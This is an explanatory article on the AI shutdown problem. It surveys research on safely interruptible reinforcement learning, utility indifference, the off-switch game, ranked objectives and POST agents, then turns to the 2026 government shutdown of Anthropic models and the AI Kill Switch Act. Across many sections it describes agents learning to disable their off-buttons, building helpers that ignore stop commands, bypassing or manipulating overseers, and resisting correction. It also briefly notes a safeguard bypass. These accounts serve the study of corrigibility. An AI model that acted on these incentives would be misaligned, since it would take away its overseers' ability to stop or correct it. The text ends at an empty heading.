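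An agent can also learn from interruptions of other agents. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Each car is rewarded for reaching its destination quickly and penalized for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. But he does not brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, since the time it saves outweighs the penalty, and this deters Adam from braking even though his brakes still work.

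Making each car safely interruptible on its own does not prevent this. The original definition also fails, because the best policy for one car depends on what the other is learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues replace it with dynamic safe interruptibility, which requires every agent to keep exploring. It also requires that, for a given situation and recorded actions, each update to an agent's estimates not depend on how likely interruptions are.

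Q-learning meets this condition if every agent records what all the agents did. Bob's car would then record its slow progress as the result of its own driving combined with Adam's braking. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten robots with five actions each have 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, joint actions in every situation. Engineers therefore often have each agent record only its own actions, and the guarantee no longer holds.

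El Mhamdi and colleagues use a game to prove that this failure can occur. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. Suppose agent B prefers 1 but chooses at random 20% of the time. If agent A chooses 0, it earns a point 10% of the time. If the operator forces B to choose 1 in 90% of rounds, A's success rate with 0 drops to 1%. A cannot tell why, so what it learns about its own action depends on how the operator treats B.

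El Mhamdi and colleagues' fix is to tell every agent after each step whether any agent was interrupted, and to discard the steps where one was. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that deleting interrupted experience could itself introduce bias. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that deletion is safe if the decision to interrupt depends on the situation and the chosen actions, but not on the result. If an operator halted a robot only after it began to skid, deleting those steps would remove every skid from its data, and the robot would learn that the floor is never slippery.

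These proofs apply to agents that store their estimates in a table. The researchers left neural networks to future work, noting that a network might adapt too closely to the situations that interruptions put it in.

### Moving the agent into a simulation

Riedl and Harrison propose hiding the interruption from the agent. When the operator presses the button, the robot's software starts feeding the agent data from a simulation and sends the agent's commands to a simulated robot. The operator can then drive the real robot away while the agent continues to collect simulated reward.

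Returning control to the agent is the difficult part, because an agent that suddenly regained control of a robot far from its work would lose reward on the way back and could learn to link the loss to the button. The software therefore makes a copy of the agent that cannot learn, and the copy steers the real robot until it reaches the highest reward the agent has ever received. Meanwhile, the original keeps learning in the simulation. The software then deletes the copy and gives the original control of the robot.

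The researchers tested this with Q-learning in their small simulated world, where a simulated person sometimes pressed a button and moved the agent away from its goal. The agent could disable the button by going to it. Training lasted 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps:

| Condition | Score per trial | Agent disables the button |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
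| Simulation, with gradual return | 9,967 | No |
| Simulation, with immediate return | 9,758 | No |

The third score equals the highest possible total, but it includes simulated reward, and the agent spent 263 steps of the trial away from its real task. When the researchers moved the button and removed the penalty for being away from the goal, the agent learned to disable the button every time with the immediate return, but not with the gradual return.

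In the second row, a Q-learning agent learned to disable its button, which seems to contradict Orseau and Armstrong's theorem. This probably happened because the algorithm did not record the forced movements as the agent's own actions, so the loss of reward counted as part of the task.

Riedl and Harrison have no proof that their method always works, and they tested it on only one simple task. The task also has to be as difficult in the simulation as in reality. The agent could learn to avoid the button if the simulated task were harder, or to seek it if the simulated task were easier. A convincing simulation of a warehouse full of people would be expensive to build, and one for the database agent would have to imitate customers and colleagues as well. Recording forced actions correctly in software seems much cheaper where it is possible.

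### Interruptions outside the theorem

The theorem covers only interruptions that replace one of the agent's actions with another. In Orseau and Armstrong's own example, a person carries the robot indoors, which the theorem does not cover because no action of the robot would have that effect. The algorithm attributes the move to whatever action it recorded, and may learn that going outside leads to being back indoors with no reward.

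Ending the episode causes a similar problem. In reinforcement learning, an episode is one attempt at a task, and anything after it ends has a value of zero. If the operator's stop ends the episode as the robot enters the corridor, the Q-learning target is 0 instead of 9. With stops half the time, the average is again 4.5, and the robot avoids the corridor. If the remaining steps would have brought negative reward, the robot could instead learn to get itself stopped. The usual fix is to treat the stop as a gap in the data and keep the estimated value of the situation in the target, which returns the target to 9.

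An agent that plans with a model of the button could predict, even before anyone has interrupted it, that a press would reduce its reward. Orseau and Armstrong prove the weaker version of safe interruptibility for one idealised planner, which is too demanding to run on any real computer. But this planner plans as if all its chosen actions will take effect, so it does not account for interruptions.

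Some engineers want robots to learn from being stopped. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) study training in which the agent loses one point for each emergency stop and receives no other reward. In one test, the supervisor stopped a simulated lunar lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground. The researchers got the lander to land by also penalising departures from its original policy, which already contained some knowledge of the task.

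If an agent trained this way could reach its off-switch, it could also avoid being stopped by disabling the switch. Orseau and Armstrong avoid this problem by assuming that the reward function is already correct, so the agent has nothing to learn from an interruption. In practice, an operator who wants a robot to keep its distance from people can penalise it for coming too close, whether or not anyone stops it.

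### Does the result apply to language-model agents?

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, so the retailer's agent does not learn from being stopped at the time. The risk arises during training, or later if the developer trains on records of interrupted sessions.

Developers commonly train language-model agents with on-policy methods called policy gradients. The model makes several attempts at a task, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods are easy to make safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt included REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, in one additional test, where it behaved differently from the other four methods. They left a full explanation to future work.

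An example shows why the guarantee does not carry over automatically. Suppose the database agent attempts a task eight times, four times with a fast method that scores 10 and four times with a slow method that scores 6. The average is 8, so training favours the fast method. If an engineer stops two of the fast attempts and they score 0, the overall average drops to 5.5. The fast attempts now average 5 and the slow ones still score 6, so training favours the slow method.

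The developer could discard the two stopped attempts, and training would again favour the fast method. But if the engineer stopped those attempts because they were about to delete customer records, discarding them would remove the evidence that the fast method is dangerous, as deleting the skids did for the robot.

Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, tried an approach between these options. They trained a simulated drone while a supervisor sometimes took over the steering. They used PPO, a common policy-gradient method that trains one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate future reward. On steps where the supervisor was steering, the researchers removed the reward signal that would have reinforced or discouraged the drone's own proposed action. The critic still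 learned from the whole flight.

This stops the algorithm from penalizing an action that the drone never performed, but it would probably still penalize the choices that led to the override. In the corridor example, the critic would learn that the point where the operator intervenes is worth 5 on average. Entering the corridor would then be worth 4.5, as under ordinary Sarsa. A fix modelled on Safe-Sarsa would need a critic that estimates what would have happened without the interruption.

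Conrad and colleagues studied how well the drone flew after regaining control, not whether it learned to avoid overrides. Interruptions disrupted its memory of earlier observations and made later collisions more likely, so a drone can crash after an interruption that was itself safe. Their best network design, which received a signal showing when the supervisor had taken over, reduced those collisions by 74% compared with a standard design.

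Research on language models has not yet shown what agents learn from being interrupted. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models the off-switch world without explaining its purpose. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored nearly perfectly on safety, but only because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect. It walked onto the tile and, after being shut down, concluded that it had collected the object. The researchers also trained smaller models with reinforcement learning, but in four other worlds, so those results do not show how interruptions affect learning. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests "interruptible" web agents, but uses the word for agents that adapt when a user changes a request partway through a task.

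*ShutdownMod* measured how often fully trained models fail to stop, so its results cannot show whether interruptions during training contributed to those failures. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, interrupt only one, and compare how often each avoids the situations in which the interruptions occurred.

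## Agents that reason about their off-switch

An agent that plans ahead may have a reason to interfere with its off-switch before anyone uses it, because a shutdown would leave its task unfinished. The shutdown problem is how to design an agent that stops on request, leaves its off-switch alone and still does useful work.

### Why most goals favour staying on

A robot that fetches coffee has a reason to stay on even if it does not fear death. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains why by repeating a line from co-author Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

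In the general argument, an agent has a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, the average of these numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that for almost any utility function, an agent can expect higher utility if it keeps running. For the same reason, it has a motive to resist changes to its goals. If an engineer reassigned the retailer's database agent to answering emails, it would copy fewer records, an outcome its current utility function rates lower.

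A counting argument suggests how common the motive to avoid shutdown might be. If an agent can settle permanently into any of ten states, one of which is shutdown, and its goal ranks them in random order, shutdown comes first for only one goal in ten. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses theorems of this kind by Alexander Turner and colleagues. The theorems apply to agents that pursue their goals perfectly.

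Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends the idea to trained agents. Training covers only some situations, so many different goals are consistent with an agent's good behaviour in training. Suppose that in a new situation, the agent can either shut down or reach n other states that it can keep returning to. Under some simplifying assumptions, n/(n + 1) of the goals they consider would lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% when n is 9.

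These arguments apply only to an agent that chooses actions for their long-term results, understands what its switch does and can interfere with it. The agent's goal must also take time to achieve, and must not include doing what its operators ask. A program that sorts photographs one at a time meets hardly any of these conditions.

The counting also depends on which goals agents are likely to have. Clark (2026) reports in *The Veto Variable* that the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined agents with randomly selected desires. Gallow found that such agents are biased towards preserving those desires and keeping their options open, but found no reason to think such an agent is more likely than not to favour its own survival.

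Thorstad rejects Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits it. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes does not need a separate lesson to know not to steal an unattended albino snake, and he expects trained models to generalise in the same way. This seems right, so we can infer little about real systems from the 90% figure. But a developer still cannot tell from good behaviour in training which of several goals an agent has learned.

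Showing that an agent would avoid shutdown is also not enough to show that it would harm people on a large scale. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* notes that Turner's argument would need a further step to reach that conclusion, such as a reason for the agent to think it must disempower humanity to stay on.

A programmer could add a routine that halts the agent when someone presses a button. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, objects that an agent able to rewrite its own code would have a motive to remove the routine, because the rest of the code still searches for ways to finish the task. Putting the controls in hardware that the agent cannot reach would prevent the removal, but would not eliminate the agent's motive to avoid being shut down.

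The programmer could also penalise interference with the button. Soares and colleagues object that this would give the agent a reason to look for forms of interference the penalty did not cover. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil. They would rather build an agent that has no motive to interfere.

### Utility indifference

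Soares and colleagues set five requirements for an agent that can reason about its off-switch. It should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, should not try to prevent a press, and should not try to cause one. Any helper agents or successors it builds should also obey shutdown commands. Within these limits, it should do its normal job.

The obvious design uses one utility function for normal work and another for shutdown, but their relative size can give the agent a reason to interfere with the button. Suppose the database agent assigns a utility of 10 to finishing the copy and 2 to shutting down properly, and the engineer has a 50% chance of pressing the button. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If disabling the button reduces the agent's utility by 1, it still gets 10 − 1 = 9, so it disables the button. If the designers raise the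 utility of shutdown to 30, the agent instead has a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by misbehaving.

Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, had proposed utility indifference as a way to keep the two values equal. In the version that the paper analyses, the agent receives a compensating term, f, if someone presses the button:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f if somebody does

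f = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press]

Here U_N is the utility function for normal work, U_S is the one for shutdown, and E is the expected value. The agent calculates f separately for each action. In the example, f is 10 − 2 = 8, so a shutdown is worth 2 + 8 = 10, the same as finishing the copy. Leaving the button alone is now worth 10 whether or not the engineer presses it, while disabling it is still worth 9. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will not give up any utility, however little, to change the probability of a press.

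Unfortunately, the agent also will not sacrifice anything to keep its shutdown behaviour. Suppose it needs helper programs and can write them either to obey stop commands, which delays the copy slightly, or to ignore them. U_S assigns a severe penalty of −1,000 if the helpers keep running after a stop.

| Helper programs | Value if nobody presses | Shutdown value U_S | Compensation f | Value if somebody presses |
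|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey stop commands | 9.9 | 2 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Ignore stop commands | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent chooses helpers that ignore stop commands, because the compensation grows to cover any damage they would do, however large. For the same reason, according to Arbital, an agent that can modify itself would not keep its own shutdown function. The result on safely interruptible Q-learning avoids this difficulty only because it assumes the agent cannot rewrite itself.

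The compensation also makes the agent behave, before anyone has pressed the button, as if nobody will. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it comes up heads and nothing if it comes up tails, so simply watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could also build a small arm that presses the agent's shutdown button whenever the coin comes up tails. Because the agent considers only the cases without a press, which are all heads, it values this plan at 10 and builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. In a more serious case, an agent that could not reach its button might commit itself to doing damage after any disappointment, so that people would shut it down.

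Other ways of combining the two utility functions cause similar problems. Arbital describes an agent that gives the button being pressed a fixed weight of 25%, whatever its real probability. If this agent bought a lottery ticket and committed to pressing the button whenever the ticket lost, it would act as though it had a 75% chance of winning.

Soares and colleagues thought that treating hypothetical outcomes differently might fix the coin-toss problem. They were less hopeful about the helper programs, because the compensation that removes the motive to resist shutdown also removes the motive to preserve the switch. A version by Armstrong avoids that failure but still leads agents to take bad gambles. The paper also leaves open how to define U_S, because it is hard to say what a proper shutdown would be for an agent that is, for example, halfway through constructing a building.

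### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the agent a reason to value its off-switch, whereas indifference makes the agent ignore it. Their robot tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that person wants, so it treats the person's decision to switch it off as evidence that its plan was bad.

In the off-switch game, the robot has a plan and three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can defer by announcing the plan and letting the person either allow it or switch the robot off. It can also switch itself off, which is worth 0.

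Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the person if it is good and −20 if it is bad, and the robot thinks it has a 60% chance of being good. Acting at once is worth:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

If the robot defers, a person who makes the wrong decision 20% of the time will allow 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones:

0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 4.8 − 1.6 = 3.2

Deferring is the best option, and it would be even better if the person never erred. But the result changes when the robot is more confident:

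| Chance that the plan is good | Act at once | Defer to a person who errs 20% of the time | Defer to a person who never errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 3.2 | 6 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 7.4 | 9.5 |

When the plan has a 95% chance of being good, the robot bypasses the person, because wrongly stopping good plans loses 1.9 on average while stopping bad ones saves only 0.8. With these payoffs, the robot defers to the person when the chance that the plan is good is between one-third and eight-ninths. It switches itself off when the chance is lower and acts without asking when it is higher.

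Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain of the plan's value, however, it has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake. Deferring to a person who decided at random would not help it at all.

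Their model of human error favors deferring more than a fixed 20% error rate does, because it assumes people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If a person wrongly stops a plan worth +10 in 20% of cases, they wrongly allow one worth −20 in only about 6%. Deferring at 95% confidence is then worth 7.5, which is still less than acting is worth. The robot starts to bypass the person at about 90% confidence, compared with 89% under the fixed error rate.

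A robot is sometimes right to act without giving a person the chance to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child a large red off-switch. If the robot's probabilities are accurate, ignoring an unreliable person produces better results on average. But an operator most wants an off-switch when those probabilities are wrong. The robot also has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain of what people want, whether or not it is right.

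The game gets more complicated when the robot and the person can see different things. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) cites a result that giving the person more information can make the robot less willing to wait, even though a better-informed person might seem more worth consulting.

### When the robot's reward model is wrong

The off-switch game assumes that the robot's set of possible reward functions includes the true one. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) showed that errors in this set can remove the robot's incentive to follow a shutdown command. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of designs in which a machine learns what a person wants while trying to provide it.

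Suppose the developers of the database agent make it uncertain whether the retailer wants the copy finished quickly or wants every field checked, but forget to include a penalty for deleting records. The agent finds a plan that deletes records but scores well on both speed and checking, and an engineer orders it to stop. Because the plan looks good whichever the retailer wants, the agent can only explain her order as a mistake. It is still uncertain which the retailer wants, but that uncertainty gives it no reason to stop.

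Soares and colleagues had raised a similar objection in 2015. They imagined an agent that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure how. It might try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist being stopped from drugging people. Designers can reduce the danger by having the agent consider more possible goals, but they cannot easily check that they have included the right one.

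### Ranked objectives

An agent that always waits for permission would not need the right kind of uncertainty. Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes giving an agent several separate objectives and ranking deference to people above its task. He motivates this with a proposition that no single reward function can satisfy all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment of a certain kind.

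These environments have three features. The first is a shutdown action, after which the agent receives a reward of 0 forever, so the agent avoids shutdown whenever continuing would bring a positive total. The second is a tampering action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest normal reward. Suppose the highest normal reward is 10 per step, the constant is 21, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Normal work can bring at most 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100, whereas tampering brings 210. The third is a set of states that people consider catastrophic but the reward function scores as slightly positive. If a valuable resource lies beyond those states, the policy that earns the most reward goes through them.

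Much of the proof's conclusion follows from assuming an environment where shutdown is worth nothing and tampering is worth more than any honest work. The proof shows that a single reward function can fail badly in such an environment, but not how often designers will face one.

Nayebi's alternative has five objectives, each with its own weight. His conditions on the weights allow this set for the plan worth +10 or −20, if any irreversible step incurs the full penalty:

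| Objective | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a person's approval | −1 or +1 | 83 |
| Keep the off-switch working | −1 to 0 | 43 |
| Tell the truth | −1 or +1 | 42 |
| Avoid irreversible effects | −1 to 0 | 41 |
| Do the task | −20 to +20 | 1 |

An agent that acts without approval loses 166 points on the top objective, falling from +83 to −83. It can gain at most 165 from the other objectives: 84 from truthfulness, 41 from avoiding irreversible effects and 40 from the task. It therefore waits even when it is 95% sure of the plan, no matter how often the person errs. Nayebi proves that with suitable weights, an agent following the best policy for a single decision always waits, tells the truth and leaves the switch working.

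The proof is weaker for a series of decisions, because the agent might give up some reward now for more later. The top objective's advantage must then exceed an allowance for all future rewards. Raising the top weight by 1 increases that advantage by 2, but also increases the allowance by 2γ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.9, the allowance grows by 18. In an appendix, Nayebi concedes that a larger top weight is not enough by itself when γ is one-half or more. Almost any agent suited to long tasks would have a γ above one-half, because at one-half a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its value.

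He suggests clipping the rewards, a common practice in machine learning. But clipping them all at the same limit would also reduce the top objective's advantage, so the remedy needs more explanation. An agent with ranked objectives might still behave well over a long task, but the proof does not yet show this.

The agent also still maximises a single number, the weighted total. The protection depends on the large top weight and on limits on every reward. Those limits exclude a tampering option as rewarding as the one in the no-go proof, so designers still have to prevent such tampering by other means.

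Nayebi requires every helper agent to inherit the same five objectives. This meets the requirement that utility indifference could not meet, provided that the inheritance cannot fail. Agents would have to learn these objectives in training, and he proves limits on how much small errors in them can matter. He acknowledges that accurately measuring truthfulness or irreversible effects over hours of work remains difficult.

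An agent that waits for approval can still cause harm. Nayebi describes an overseer who approves everything, so that a perfectly obedient agent carries out a harmful plan. An engineer asked to approve each of 100 deletions a minute would probably start approving everything too.

### No preference about how long to run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked which features of an agent's preferences cause it to interfere with its shutdown button. In his first theorem, as Thorstad sets it out, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent, that it prefers a higher chance of a better result, and that it plans by predicting its own later choices. It also assumes that the agent has no objection to tampering itself, so it compares only what happens afterwards.

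Suppose the shutdown button has a 50% chance of being pressed if the agent does nothing, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what would happen without one, and try to cause a press if it prefers what would happen after one, so any preference between the two is enough to make it interfere. According to Clark, Thornley also proved that agents will often give up something they value to influence the button, and that more patient agents will give up more.

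Exact indifference would be fragile. If the agent were indifferent between a short run with three coins and a long run with six, one extra coin in the long run would give it a reason to prevent shutdown. Thornley instead proposes that the agent have no preference between runs of different lengths. Unlike indifference, a lack of preference remains when one option improves slightly. For example, a person who cannot rank a career in law against one in music will probably still be unable to after a law firm offers another £10 a year.

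Thornley calls this condition "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is a complete run of the agent. The agent still prefers six coins to five when both runs are the same length. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he argues that POST and some further conditions lead an agent to ignore how likely each run length is when choosing what to do.

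Suppose that interfering with the button costs one coin and raises the chance of a long run from 50% to 90%:

| | Short run | Long run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 3 coins | 6 coins | 4.5 coins |
| Prevent a press | 2 coins | 5 coins | 4.7 coins |

An ordinary agent interferes with its shutdown button because doing so raises the average number of coins it collects. An agent of the kind Thornley proposes compares the options separately for each run length. Interfering would leave it with fewer coins whether the run is short or long, so it doesn't interfere.

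Thornley and colleagues first tried to train this behaviour in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025). Their agents moved around small grids collecting coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. Over a series of games, an agent received a smaller reward for a game length it had already chosen often. The best strategy was therefore to vary the length at random and collect as many coins as possible each time.

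The researchers score agents on two measures. Usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. Neutrality measures how evenly it chooses among the lengths:

Neutrality = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each length, and Σ means adding the results for all lengths. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores 0.47. Thorstad reports that in a 2026 follow-up, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained deep reinforcement learning agents that came close to the best possible score on both measures.

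The grid experiments test only part of the proposal. A perfectly neutral agent still presses the button half the time, so a high score shows only that the agent does not favour longer games. Thornley's theoretical argument, not the experiments, supports the expectation that it would not give up reward for a longer run. A grid with a few coins is also weak evidence about an agent that understands its situation and could lose months of work.

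Thorstad objects that neutrality wastes opportunities. He compares the agent's reasoning to a bad argument that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not the authorities jail you, you will be better off having kept the money. But not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, a neutral agent ignores the fact that pressing the button would give it time to collect more. If a short game offers one coin and a long game 100, the neutral agent averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent collects 100.

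He calls this loss a safety tax, and notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. In practice, a warehouse robot with no preference about how long it runs might not recharge its battery. A designer would have to decide whether less interference with the off-switch is worth this loss, which depends on how likely the interference would otherwise be.

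### From some resistance to catastrophe

Thorstad doubts that interference is likely in the cases that matter most. Concern about existential risk is justified only if it is hard to build a competent agent that stops when asked in cases where its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe; occasional resistance is not enough. He argues that neither the theorems, without further assumptions, nor experiments with little at stake establish this. The low failure rates in *ShutdownMod* are consistent with his view, though none of its tests involved serious harm.

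Thorstad's main objection to Thornley's theorem is that it describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. He gives the example of a dog that would rather keep something it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request can change an agent's choice in two ways. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes will object to tampering with the shutdown button after someone has asked it to stop. The request is also evidence that continuing would be harmful.

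The strength of that evidence depends on how reliable the agent thinks the request is. The robot that is 95% sure its plan is good carries on if a person who errs 20% of the time tells it to stop, because its confidence falls only to 83% and acting is still worth 4.8. But if people issue an urgent warning about only one good plan in 1,000 and about nine bad plans in ten, such a warning lowers the robot's confidence to about 2%, and it stops. Thorstad's argument is therefore strongest for clear, well-founded warnings from people who rarely give them.

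Thorstad's opponents can reply that the agent may be badly mistaken about human preferences or not care about them, even when people state them emphatically. Thorstad accepts that they can argue this, but says they would have to defend the claim, which goes far beyond Thornley's result. He adds that an agent that does not always do what people want is still very different from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

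Carey's case gives the reply some support, because an agent whose reward model leaves out the relevant harm can dismiss even an urgent warning as a mistake. The case shows that such an agent is possible, but not that developers are likely to build one. Thorstad argues persuasively that we cannot use the theorems to determine how likely a catastrophe is. But an engineer cannot rely on an off-switch merely because nobody has proved that the agent will resist it.

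### Oversight as a cost

Clark, a mathematician at Eastern University in Pennsylvania, tries to derive a motive for resistance without counting possible goals. His preprint treats the human power to intervene as a standing risk to whatever the agent is trying to do. If the agent would achieve X without any intervention, v is the probability of an intervention and L is the expected loss from one, it can expect to achieve:

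X − vL

Suppose X is 10, v is 10% and L is 8. Oversight then lowers the agent's expected value by 0.8. Halving the probability of an intervention would recover 0.4, so the agent has a reason to take any step that does this and loses it less than 0.4. If there is no such step, for instance because the controls are in hardware it cannot reach and it cannot influence the people in charge, the agent still expects to lose 0.8 but has no worthwhile way to reduce the loss.

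The argument does not depend on the content of the goal, but Clark restricts it to agents that see no benefit in being corrected, either as information about their goal or as a way to catch their own mistakes. If the engineer's interventions also prevented errors that would lose the agent 1.5 on average, oversight would be worth a net 0.7, and the agent would have a reason to keep it. The robot in the off-switch game defers under the same condition. The argument also assumes that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes, so it does not apply to Thornley's agents. Clark describes the basic claim, with its conditions attached, as "nearly analytic", meaning that it almost follows from the definitions.

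His more interesting conclusion is that an agent that really aims at human welfare has no reason to eliminate people, but might still gain by making them less likely to intervene, for example by becoming indispensable. Suppose 1,000 people oversee a system that serves 8 billion. If manipulating the overseers harms only them, it affects one person in 8 million, so an agent that adds up everyone's welfare would give that harm very little weight.

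Clark accepts that this conclusion fails if losing control over the system harms everyone it governs, or if the goal forbids manipulation outright instead of letting the system weigh it against other benefits. He also acknowledges that the argument gives the direction of the incentive but not its strength, and that researchers disagree about how many real systems have goals as settled as the argument requires. Its most useful implication for designers is that an agent should expect correction to improve its work, and that a concern for human welfare does not guarantee that it will.

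## Who may order a shutdown

An override needs someone with the authority to use it, even if no system can resist it. For a hosted model, this is normally the company that runs it, but governments increasingly want that authority too. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to get two of Anthropic's models switched off, and a bill in Congress would create a specific power to order shutdowns. In August the European Commission gained the power to take models off the EU market.

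### The June shutdown

On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employs. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order did not explain the national security concern in any detail.

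Anthropic believed that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It still supported a government power to block unsafe deployments, as long as the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It therefore disabled both models for everyone. A partial stop can only be as selective as the company's controls allow. The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. The next day, Bove (2026) reported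 in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was available again worldwide.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The copy on Lieu's website is dated ten days earlier, so the introduced version may differ in detail.

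The bill would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. A system would be covered only if the company also offers it to others, through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year.

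The revenue test could leave out the newest models if regulators applied it to each model separately. A model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so the company would have no duties for it until 2028, when a newer model might already have replaced it. CISA could prevent this by adding up the revenue from all of a company's models.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from processing requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

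The government's emergency power depends on a "covered incident", which is any of these events outside structured testing:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
- Unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
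- A loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Except for the one on unintended behaviour, the rules set no minimum level of harm. This would let the government act before anyone is hurt, but the rules could also cover trivial events. If customers sent a hosted agent a million stop requests a month and it ignored 1% of them, in line with the *ShutdownMod* results, the company might have 10,000 incidents a month to report, each within 15 days of learning about it. The duty to report them would depend largely on whether ending one agent's session counts as shutting down the system.

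After a covered incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a response proportionate to its nature and immediacy. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would carry out the order itself, and Anadolu Agency notes that officials would get no direct access to its servers. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would verify its compliance, and the Secretary would report to Congress.

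A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiration date for an order.

Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. Even the smaller fine would exceed the daily revenue of a company that takes in $500 million a year, which is about $1.4 million. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $137 million a day and could pay the larger fine with 15% of that. The bill exempts technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them, so a company whose off-switch failed in an emergency might avoid a fine by repairing it afterwards.

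On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January. Eastland reported that congressional leaders agreed in early December on the three measures to attach to the annual defence package. The kill-switch bill is not among them, as all three concern sales of chips and chip-making equipment. If it does not pass in time, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Their position has improved, because Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House that his party controls, and Moran co-chairs a new AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members, according to Lau and colleagues.

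### Would it have applied to the Hugging Face breach?

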